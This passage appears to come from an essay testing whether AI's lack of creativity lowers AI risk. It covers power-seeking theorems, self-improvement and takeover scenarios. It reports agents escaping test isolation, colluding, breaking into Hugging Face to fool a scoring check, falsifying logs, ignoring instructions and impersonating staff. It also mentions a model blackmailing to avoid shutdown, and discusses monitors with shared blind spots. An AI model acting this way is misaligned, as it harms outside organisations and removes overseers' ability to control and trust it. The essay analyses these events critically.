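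The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis is that a wide range of final goals would lead a capable agent to the same few intermediate goals. These include staying in existence, keeping its final goals unchanged, improving its own thinking and technology, and acquiring resources.

The argument does not assume a survival instinct. As one of Meadows's readers put it on Deep Dish, an AI that cares only about paperclips will conclude that there are more paperclips in futures where it still exists.

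Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A small example shows how it works. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it choose among nine others. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. Now take ten different rewards and deal them out to the ten states at random. The shutdown state gets the highest reward one time in ten. In every other case, the best policy starts by staying on:

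share of rewards that favour staying on = 9 ÷ 10 = 90 percent

The theorem relies on symmetry, so it doesn't need random rewards. If the options that remain after one action include a copy of all the options that remain after another, then any reward function that favours the second action can be turned into one that favours the first by swapping the rewards between matching states. So among all the ways of rearranging a reward function among the states, at least as many favour the action that leaves more options as favour the other. "Power" in the paper means how well an optimal agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible rewards. An agent has more power in a state that is useful for many different goals.

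The theorem covers only environments with a finite number of states, in which the agent always knows which state it is in and follows the best possible policy for its reward. No language model does that in the real world. "Most reward functions" also means most of the mathematically possible ones, and developers don't choose rewards at random. In the example, a designer who wants the agent to shut down can give shutdown the highest reward. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, later showed that similar results hold for many systems that are far from optimal, as long as changing the goal can redirect what they do.

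The theorem therefore can't be used to estimate how likely any actual agent is to resist being shut down, but it does show that the tendency can come from the options in the environment. The proof doesn't require the agent to have a psychology or to create an explanation.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes when the problem is more likely to appear. He imagines that people give a system a main goal and an approximate description, in ordinary language, of what it must not do. If the system can easily reach the goal while respecting every reading of the rules, all goes well. If it can't, it searches for loopholes, much as a company pays lawyers to find a profitable reading of the law. On this account, people should expect the most trouble from capable agents with very difficult or impossible tasks.

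### What a dangerous agent needs

Many agents don't seek power and could do little with it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists three properties of the systems that worry him.

Carlsmith calls the first property advanced capability, which means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering, hacking or persuasion. If the creativity claim is true on the novelty reading, AI will not outperform the best scientists at founding new theories. But Carlsmith's definition requires this at only some of these tasks, and AI has already changed more minds than elite debaters, by making more claims per conversation.

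The second property is planning, which means that the system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans. A chess engine plans, though its model covers only a chessboard. A critical rationalist could say, largely correctly, that a model of the real world must contain explanations. The system can use explanations that people created and wrote down, much as an engineer can use Newton's laws without being able to discover them.

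Carlsmith calls the third property strategic awareness. A system has it if its model of the world represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and its surroundings. For example, the model might represent that an operator can end the system's run, or that money buys computing time. A system can learn all of this from ordinary text.

None of the three properties requires explanatory creativity, although creativity would make each of them more formidable. Deutsch's best reply is that when a plan goes wrong in a way nobody has written about, a system that can only use existing explanations may misunderstand its situation and keep making the same mistake. That is a weakness, but an agent that misunderstands its situation can still do harm.

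Carlsmith's argument also depends on premises about why people would build and deploy systems with these properties, how hard it is to make them safe, and whether people could correct them in time. He does not claim that such systems are bound to seize power. He multiplied his probabilities for all the premises to get about a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, and later raised that estimate to more than 10 percent. Deutsch would reject the numbers, but he could accept the three properties without giving up any of his claims about persons.

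### Nothing at stake

Meadows wrote on Deep Dish that he has "no beef" with instrumental convergence, but he denies that language models are agents. In his original Deep Dish essay, he argued that agents have skin in the game. An amoeba that makes a bad enough mistake ceases to exist, whereas a language model that leaves a security hole in somebody's software loses nothing. It may apologize, but its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) don't change. He concluded that a language model has no impetus to act on the world, and that any agency it seems to have reflects that of its designers and users.

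In the follow-up, Meadows addressed an apparent counterexample, a test Anthropic had described in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. He replied that the researchers had prompted Claude to play that part, and that otherwise it "happily dies billions of times a day" as people finish their conversations.

He may be right that nothing matters to a language model, but a system only has to keep steering towards a result to be dangerous. A guided missile has nothing at stake and destroys itself when it succeeds, yet it will follow an aircraft that turns. Ali Afroz, another of Meadows's readers, made the same point in the comments, writing that if an AI behaves as though it had a goal, it doesn't matter whether the goal is really its own.

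An agent's persistent pursuit of a goal can come from both its training and its instructions. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for finishing tasks, so it strengthens habits that help finish them, often including persistence. The instructions stay in the record that the model reads before each action, so they can still guide it after a thousand actions.

Olle Häggström goes further and rejects the distinction between having a goal and having a goal of one's own. In the comments below *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, Häggström (2022) argues that people's goals are also shaped by genes, upbringing and education. This does not fully answer Deutsch, who thinks people can criticise and change the goals they inherit. But if Deutsch is right that only people can do this, an agent without that creativity is harder to trust with a badly chosen goal, because it is more likely to carry on where a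 person could decide that the order is senseless and stop.

Meadows also suggested that an agent needs at least a standing reward signal, a persistent state in which it can pursue objectives, and some way of intervening in the world. In 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that language models met these requirements. He pointed out that agents that did well on hour-long test tasks still struggled to order a burrito. The loop now meets the second and third requirements, at least for a while, because the record persists and the tools act on the world. Agents still lack a standing reward signal, since their weights don't change as they work, but their instructions serve a similar purpose.

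Part of his objection still stands: a goal that exists only in a record is lost when the record is lost. This limits how long a single agent can pursue a goal, but it's less clear that it limits a group of agents.

### Whether capable agents become good

In the same 2012 paper, Bostrom argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. On this view, an agent that becomes more capable won't necessarily come to understand that it shouldn't hurt people. Deutsch and Meadows disagree with him.

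Meadows argues on Deep Dish that an explainer more advanced than people would be morally better than people, and would never spend its time turning the universe into paperclips. In his view, a universal explainer can understand morality, and people do so by proposing moral explanations, criticising them and keeping the best, as they do in science. He thinks it is no coincidence that science sped up in the same period that brought universal suffrage and the abolition of slavery.

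The usual objection is Hume's observation that no statement about what is implies a statement about what ought to be. Deutsch answers that people can still use facts to criticise moral explanations, as Meadows recounts in the follow-up on Deep Dish. A bestselling book by a slave would not have logically disproved the claim that providence intended black people to be slaves, but it would have wrecked many of the explanations people gave for slavery.

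This explains well how moral argument can make progress, but it doesn't show that every explainer will take part in the argument or act on its result. Lance Bush, who teaches psychology at Cornell, asked Meadows why explainers should converge on moral values any more than on a favourite colour. Afroz added that an AI devoted to making paperclips could explain its behaviour perfectly well by saying that somebody programmed it to make them.

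Meadows conceded that his position had been "pretty confused" and made a narrower claim instead: that an AGI's goals could always be explained, at least in principle, and that people could reason with it as they do with each other. He admitted that serial killers and dictators are universal explainers too.

Even if the original argument is correct and every universal explainer ends up good, this would reassure us only about systems that can create moral explanations. If the creativity claim is true, present AI can't do that. A chess engine, for example, doesn't become kinder as it gets stronger. Critical rationalists who accept the creativity claim should therefore expect Bostrom's thesis to hold for today's AI, whether or not they think it holds for AGI.

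Pinker's use of Hume has the same problem. If goals are independent of intelligence, a machine could serve people forever without resentment, as he says, but it could also serve a terrorist or follow a badly written instruction without misgivings.

A better reason for comfort is that language models learn from human writing, which contains a great deal of moral thought. One of Meadows's readers, Igor, observed that current models seem to understand human values reasonably well. They don't have to create moral explanations if they can absorb ours. But Igor wasn't sure this would last as later stages of training came to dominate. A model can also recognize that an action is wrong and still take it.

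### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had started tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained private data.

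These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

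The trouble began mostly with agents given tasks that had no legitimate solution, which the test's designers had included without realizing it. Within hours the agents had a way to produce correct answers by cheating. But they assumed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answers and disqualify cheats, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scoring program worked, and secondarily to steal answers.

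According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI ran no such check. The agents could have submitted their answers on the first day and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of them broke into another company, Hugging Face, looking for a way around a check that did not exist. A critical rationalist can fairly call this a failure of criticism, because the agents based an enormous effort on an assumption they had taken from a research paper. But the failure made the episode worse, since agents that understood their situation better would have cheated on the test without breaking into Hugging Face.

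The episode fits Bengio's account of goals and rules well. The agents could not reach the goal by permitted means, and they moved on to means that nobody had permitted. They even recognized in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined the attack anyway. Their reasons included the usefulness of the research and a general inclination to help their "peers".

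The incident also bears on Meadows's objection. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances on the test, because the results would help the others, and several ended their own runs this way. A system with a strong instinct to survive would hardly have done that, so Meadows seems to be right that these agents lacked one. But neither that lack nor each agent's short life made the group harmless. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newer one with the same task and a larger budget, which continued to pursue the goal after the first agent had ended and went on to organize the work of hundreds of others.

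For the same reason, the incident is an imperfect example of instrumental convergence. The agents acquired resources and access that helped them pursue their goal, as the thesis predicts, but they protected the project more than themselves.

The agents sometimes falsified the records of their own actions. At least 96 of the transcripts contain false entries, all of which seem to have been small tests. The agents were trying to deceive the scoring program. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the full report that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

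The attack began to end largely without human intervention. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons investigators could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until about a week after the breach, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

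OpenAI describes the episode as a side effect of testing. The main model was internal and unavailable to the public, and the agents were "operating under reduced safeguards", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). That is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from a public chatbot, but it is less reassuring about OpenAI, which had chosen the safeguards and believed its isolation would hold.

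Cotra drew a much more alarming conclusion. Compared with the incidents of six months earlier, she wrote, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026)). That impression is hard to check, and the report she helped write does not measure how close the incident was to a takeover. It deliberately excludes the question of whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

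The report has other limits. OpenAI could redact confidential details and set the report's scope, which excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of access to its models. They needed this access because no person could have read so many long transcripts in the time available. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity in the attack. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk says the model's analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The report's counts of agents and messages are more reliable than its explanation of why the agents acted.

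### Other agents and other companies

Hugging Face was one of several victims. Between April and July, Claude models reached the internet during tests and broke into the systems of three real organisations, according to Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*. The tests ran in an outside company's misconfigured environment. The article describes a very similar case in May, when a Google Gemini model got out of a misconfigured environment and breached three companies.

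These models got access to real targets because of misconfiguration. A model that attacks a real company during a test of hacking skill may just be following its instructions in the wrong place, so these cases are weaker evidence of unwanted goals than the July attack. They are good evidence that an agent can cause damage without unwanted goals, just by being mistaken about where it is working.

Some incidents were unrelated to hacking tests. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* that agents also submitted a federal form after people had told them not to, and took data from a state website without paying for it. The harm was small, but the instruction not to submit the form was very clear.

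Nobody knows how common such behaviour is. Manifold Security, which sells protection against it, had counted 59 public incidents by 30 October in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that companies took a median of 70 days to disclose these incidents and fully explained the cause in only 24 percent of cases. The count can't be used to calculate a rate, because it omits the incidents that companies kept quiet and the far larger number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

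More recently, in October, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents a task with no solution to see how they would behave. It told them to get the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from a mathematics test belonging to the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account based on reporting by BleepingComputer, reports that they made 36,411 requests to a test page in three hours and tried more than 200 times to access confidential records. Some posed as staff.

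When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognized the substitution and went back to the real one, just as Romeo looks for another way to Juliet when he meets a wall. This followed their instructions, since Trajectory Labs had given them a goal and told them to keep trying whatever happened. But the agents chose their own methods, and nobody had told them to attack a website or impersonate anyone.

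Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The experiment had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the behaviour came from the order never to stop. The July agents went to similar lengths without such an order.

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a different kind of failure. One of its agents had lost its earlier context and then written, but never run, programs that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI suspects this was a side effect of safety training that teaches models to resist malicious instructions, but it isn't sure.

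In the same article, Stuart Russell says that "significant loss of control" is already happening, and that the next cases could easily come from financial markets. So far the damage has mainly been stolen data, unwanted traffic and wasted time, which is nowhere near a catastrophe. The incidents show that agents can pursue goals without being persons, but not how far such agents can get against people who are prepared for them.

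### Chimpanzees and controls

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers taught sign language to chimpanzees and reported having conversations with them. One chimpanzee, Washoe, saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". Her trainers took this as a new name for the animal, but she may just have been signing about the water and then about the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim was mostly responding to prompts from his teachers.

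Summerfield and colleagues (2025) warn in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI "scheming" is repeating these mistakes. They say the research relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and describes behaviour in words that presuppose intentions. A model that writes about deceiving its makers may be continuing a story started in the prompt.

Much of what people found frightening about the July incident is open to this criticism. Mother Jones quotes an agent whose reasoning included the words "We should obey collective", and reports that agents said they were "sacrificing" themselves for the "swarm". Language models are trained on many stories about swarms, so this wording may reflect those stories more than any loyalty between the agents.

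The criticism has less force against the behavioural claims. Whatever "sacrifice" meant, some agents ended their own runs and sent information to the others, and hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face. A company whose data is stolen suffers the same loss even if the thief was playing a role. Critical rationalists have even more reason to find a behavioural description sufficient, since they already deny that there is a person behind the words.

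Controls would still help, because they could show what causes the behaviour. The July investigators studied only agents that had used the message board, so we can't tell from their data how many others found it and didn't use it. They also had no matching group of agents with solvable tasks and the same opportunities.

A simulation can provide some of what is missing, since researchers can run it many times with different models and without risk to outsiders. But comparing how many attacks two models complete would still not separate their inclination to attack from their skill. If a newer model completed more unrequested attacks than an older one, it might be starting more of them, or it might just be finishing a larger share of those it starts.

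## Scenarios that weaken if AI cannot create explanations

Scenarios in which people lose control of the world require AI to do far more than it did in the attack on Hugging Face. In one, AI improves itself until nobody can keep up with it. In another, AI systems seize power, and in a third, people hand over so much of the work of running society that they lose control without any conflict. The creativity claim matters more here than it did for known weapons or stolen passwords. If a step in one of these scenarios needs a new explanation, and only people can create one, the scenario cannot get past that step without human help.

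### Self-improvement and dead ends

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

A loop of AI self-improvement doesn't require any program to rewrite its own code. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automatic tests and computer hardware, provided that the improvements from one round help to produce the next. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter test. Each system has to help build one that is better than itself at improving AI, so that the next gain takes less effort or the same effort produces a bigger gain, and this has to continue with each new system.

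Deutsch considers runaway improvement one of the least plausible parts of the doom scenario. In the dialogue Walker hosted, he said people believe in it because they imagine AI improving its own hardware. That would take science, which needs experiments, and experiments take time however fast the machine thinks.

Deutsch's uranium example gives another reason, because a machine that never thought of uranium could only have kept improving things like steam engines. He thinks every line of research eventually gets stuck this way, since sooner or later the solution lies outside what the machine's designers thought relevant. In his view, gradual progress needs unforeseeable knowledge just as big breakthroughs do, because small amounts of progress, he said, "always run into a dead end."

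This may be right, but it doesn't tell us how far away the dead end is. Self-improvement could also begin with better algorithms instead of hardware. Algorithmic improvements have cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Human researchers found most of those improvements, but AI is now good at parts of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether a model can reproduce published research using the original code and data. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. AI agents have also beaten a human baseline at training a small language model quickly.

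These tasks suit search because a computer can score the results. Software research still needs experiments, so Deutsch's point about time applies to it too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, and experiments used most of the rest. But an experiment on a computer can be much quicker than building a chip factory, and a company with more chips can run more experiments at once.

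Cunningham and colleagues also give what amounts to a mathematical version of the dead end. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which costs 50 units of computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them:

total cost = 50 + (50 ÷ improvement)

If AI makes its process ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 to 55. At a million times as efficient, the total is still just over 50. AI can therefore at most double the overall efficiency, in what they call a "growth spurt", until somebody improves the other process.

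If self-improvement requires a new explanation, an AI without creativity cannot continue on its own. But the companies that build AI employ people who can supply one. The claim that AI lacks creativity is therefore an argument against self-improvement without people, but a much weaker one against rapid improvement in which people provide the occasional new idea and AI does everything else.

How much AI could speed up research depends on how much of the work only people can do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude has written more of Anthropic's code, human review has become the bottleneck. If the work only people can do takes a tenth of the time that research takes now, research could go at most ten times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly. Even with that limit, ten years of progress in one year would leave the rest of society very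 little time to adjust.

### Two rejected papers

Nobody knows how much AI research needs new explanations. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can do the kind of research that seems most likely to need them. The researchers found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made them public. For each paper, they gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central research question, six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing power for experiments. The teams, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

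The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents' behavior illustrates Deutsch's argument well. They started with hypotheses much like the ones the authors had first tried, tested them on small or artificial datasets, soon dropped the most ambitious ones, and never came up with better ones. A separate AI reviewer rejected every draft, often for the same faults that the experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. One agent was trying to detect when a model's data no longer resemble its training data. When its early attempts failed, it argued that no such detector could exist. In Popper's terms, the agents had conjectures and received good criticism, but did not respond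 with new conjectures.

Kirgis and colleagues describe this as a lack of creative problem solving, though some of them think the agents reasoned badly or got locked into their first idea. Poor management of time and money may also have contributed, since both agents left more than half their model budget unspent. When the researchers repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol, it used up the budget in just over two days but still failed in much the same way.

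Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew they were reading AI-written work and already had their own answers. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model. The results are still the best evidence here for the creativity claim, because the agents had the resources and engineering skill they needed and the questions were not on the web. The results don't show whether AI progress depends on research like this or mostly on improving measures that a computer can check.

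### How strong the loop is

Anthropic's figures suggest that AI has taken over much of the work of AI research and development without transforming its pace. Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that, on the research organisation Epoch AI's scale, Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from general instructions, with a person supervising. At the next and highest level, it would identify a problem, solve it and deploy the solution with nobody involved. Claude had not reached that level in any of the work Anthropic measured.

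Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how much AI did in each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The index therefore depends on Claude models assessing Claude's work. It also measures AI's share of the work rather than its share of the ideas. A company could give AI 99 percent of its tasks and still rely on people for the idea that made those tasks worth doing.

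According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe AI had yet doubled its speed. Outsiders have reason to treat such judgements carefully, because METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its case on automated research. The February report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and it left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

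Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how strong the loop would have to be to sustain itself. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more researchers or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On their rough figures, 1 percent more research effort yields about 1 percent more efficient algorithms, which add about 0.065 points to the index. So if a model that is one point better increases a company's research effort by some percentage, the loop returns:

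extra points = 0.065 × percentage increase in research effort

The loop sustains itself if each one-point gain in a model's score leads to a gain of at least one more point, which requires research productivity to rise by about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

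The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of the Claude model of February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At that rate, each point would lead to about 0.6 of a further point. Progress would speed up considerably, but each round would add less than the one before.

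Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. If we instead use Anthropic's statement that its research is not yet going twice as fast, the gain is less than 4.5 percent per point. This comparison is crude, because the pace of research is not the same as staff productivity, but it puts the loop even further below the threshold.

These are averages over a period in which AI went from being nearly useless to doing much of the work, so the latest models may add more per point. The loop could also weaken if experiments need more chips than companies can get, or if the easy improvements run out. Two members of the team wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they do not find the evidence for any such bottleneck overwhelming and "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

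AI might also get much better at coding, mathematics and tuning algorithms, where a computer can check the answer, but remain poor at finding major breakthroughs. A critical rationalist who holds the novelty reading should expect something like this narrow acceleration. It would reduce the worry about a machine that outthinks humanity at everything, but would be less reassuring about computer crime, because coding is one of the skills that would improve fastest.

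### Takeover with unknown technology

Some takeover stories depend on technology that nobody has. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that designs molecular machines far beyond anything people can make, tricks someone into assembling the first ones, and uses their successors to kill everyone before anyone knows there is a conflict.

This scenario is much weaker if AI cannot create explanations. The machines might not require new physics, and a search could in principle find a design without explaining why it works, but the search would need a way to score candidate designs. AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from more than 100,000 structures that scientists had already determined by experiment. No such record exists for machines that nobody has built. An AI would have to either run the experiments, which take time and might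 attract attention, or understand the machines well enough to predict what they would do, which looks very much like creating an explanation.

So anyone who accepts the novelty reading has good reason to think this kind of takeover is unlikely. Yudkowsky would answer that his example is only a lower bound, and that something much more intelligent than people would think of better plans, but that answer assumes AI can create explanations, which is the ability in dispute.

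### Takeover by known means

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes a version that needs no exotic technology. He supposes that AI is only about as capable as people. Because training a model takes far more computing power than running it, he estimates that the computers used to create the first such AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If the copies tried to take power, they could earn money, break into computer systems, recruit people, and set up somewhere that governments could not easily reach.

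The AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario can do all the mental work that people can do, including research. If AI cannot create explanations, the copies would still be an enormous workforce, but one that can only apply textbook knowledge and cannot add new theories to it.

People have often seized power without new theories. In April 1967 a group of Greek colonels took over their country in a single night using Prometheus, the army's existing plan for dealing with a communist uprising. They needed tanks and soldiers who followed orders. Karnofsky's scenario likewise depends on cooperation and access, since hundreds of millions of AI copies can do little if they work against each other or cannot reach anything important.

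Copies of one model start with the same weights, which may make it easier for them to cooperate. The July attack showed that hundreds of agents can work together when nobody wants them to, but those agents were all trying to pass similar tests. Copies with other instructions might guard the networks that rebelling copies wanted to break into, and rival companies would have their own models.

In *Responses to Critics*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss the possibility that powerful AI systems that share human values might hold back those that don't. They think this could fail if the systems that share human values are less capable, or if destroying humanity is relatively easy even with other AIs defending it. A takeover therefore requires enough copies, though not all of them, to overcome the people and AI systems that resist.

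Access is the harder requirement. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Karnofsky's estimate is about ten thousand times as many. Anthropic screens every action before its agents carry it out, and it blocked one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. The restrictions therefore have some effect, though many of the blocked actions may have been harmless mistakes.

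According to Mint, a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes only about 50 to humans. Limits on what agents can reach are therefore only as reliable as the software that enforces them. If the monitoring software were a model with the same blind spots as the agents, a trick that worked once might work every time.

Even agents that escaped would depend on people to maintain power stations and replace broken chips until robots could do it. This makes extinction by known means much harder than catastrophe, because AI systems that killed everyone would soon lose their electricity. A system that has the goal of continuing to run therefore has a good reason to keep people alive, but not every system has that goal, as some of the July agents ended their own runs to help the others.

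On the novelty reading, the creativity claim does little to rule out Karnofsky's version. The main protection is that AI does not yet control enough for it to happen. Companies and governments weaken this protection whenever they give AI more control, and they could do so without any AI seeking it.

### Losing control gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people might lose control even if no AI tries to take it. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on. If AI fills these roles more cheaply, companies and governments will have less reason to keep people satisfied.

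Each change could make the others worse. A company that employs nobody could still spend its profits on lobbying, and a government that taxed such companies would depend less on its citizens' goodwill. Many governments that rely on oil revenue already tax their citizens little and give them little say. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly in extinction.

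The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh uses a broader term, accumulative risks, for dangers that build up like this. In these, many smaller changes weaken society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. She distinguishes them from decisive risks, in which an abrupt event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline.

Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics contrasts decisive and accumulative risks in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Nuclear war is a decisive risk because a few people control the weapons and could start it on purpose. A financial crisis is an accumulative risk. Banks reduce their cash reserves for years without trouble because a bank that runs short can borrow from another. Then the reserves get so low that one shock spreads through the whole system. Until then, no failure is bad enough to make regulators act.

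The creativity claim bears on the safety inference because it implies that AI will level off. Cappelen and colleagues list such a technical plateau among the ways humanity might survive, since AI would never become powerful enough to destroy it. Vredenburgh objects that a plateau does not remove accumulative risk, which comes from how widely people use AI and how they connect it to other systems. AI that had leveled off could still run the tax office, the bank and the power grid.

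Cappelen and colleagues reply that their definition covers this case. If relatively weak AI systems led to human extinction over hundreds of years, AI would not have reached a technical plateau as they define it, because it would have proved powerful enough to cause extinction. That makes the definition consistent but much less useful, because nobody could tell that AI had reached a safe plateau until those centuries had passed.

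Critical rationalists answer that open societies are good at noticing and correcting gradual mistakes. Deutsch told Pinker that critics of democracy once had arguments against it that seemed decisive. They said that 51 percent of voters would tax the other 49 percent into starvation, but "just nothing like that happened". He credits traditions of criticism, the habits and institutions through which a society keeps questioning itself.

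He is right that people should distrust neat arguments for inevitable decline. But when democracy passed that test, governments and employers needed their critics' work, taxes and military service. Gradual disempowerment would remove this need, so the precedent is weaker than it looks.

Each further use of AI may also be reasonable. Vredenburgh applies this to the precautionary principle, the rule that people should avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. One more use of AI usually brings a clear benefit and hardly any extra risk, so the principle doesn't rule it out. The principle supports caution only if someone considers all the decisions together, and usually nobody makes them together. The decisions also get harder to reverse over time because, as Cappelen and colleagues observe, AI would be difficult to remove from an economy that uses it everywhere.

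### Who keeps leverage if only people can explain

The scenario in which AI replaces all human workers is weaker if only people can create new explanations, because companies that need those explanations will have to keep paying some people. Cheap AI could also raise their pay. For example, someone with a good idea for a drug would be worth more to a company that could use AI to get all the routine work done overnight.

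It is less clear how many people this would protect. UNESCO counted just under nine million full-time researchers in 2018, fewer than three in every thousand workers worldwide. Creativity is not confined to laboratories, as Deutsch would point out. A nurse who works out why a patient keeps falling has created an explanation, and on his view everyone has the ability to do this. But having the ability does not guarantee that anyone will pay for it. Most employers pay mainly for work that follows known methods. If AI did all of that work, employers might keep one nurse in ten to think about the puzzling cases.

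Explanations are also easy to copy. A driver who stops working immediately stops earning money for her employer, but machines can keep using a published theory without the scientist who wrote it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Creative people would therefore have bargaining power only over ideas they had not yet shared. A ruler content with existing technology could do without them for a long time.

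Political power depends even less on new explanations. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader. They had tanks in the streets, but the coup collapsed within three days, partly because members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Refusing did not require them to create a theory.

Deutsch says that AI must be obedient. If he is right, an army of AI-controlled weapons would lack the protection that mattered in 1991. The same is true of much administrative work, such as processing permits or drawing up lists of suspects, which can be done by following rules. An obedient program would carry out a monstrous order that a clerk might block by losing the file. Existing systems are not perfectly obedient, but an agent that ignores instructions because it misunderstands its task does not offer the same protection as a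 soldier who refuses out of conscience.

If AI cannot create explanations, gradual disempowerment is less likely to end with AI in charge of everyone. It may instead end with a small group of people in charge of AI, a few creative people whom they need, and a majority with no leverage over either. Whether that becomes a catastrophe depends on what the group in charge decides to do. The majority would depend on that group's goodwill for food and safety, and people in that position have sometimes fared very badly.

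### Verdicts

The creativity claim gives very different amounts of protection depending on the scenario and on how one reads it.

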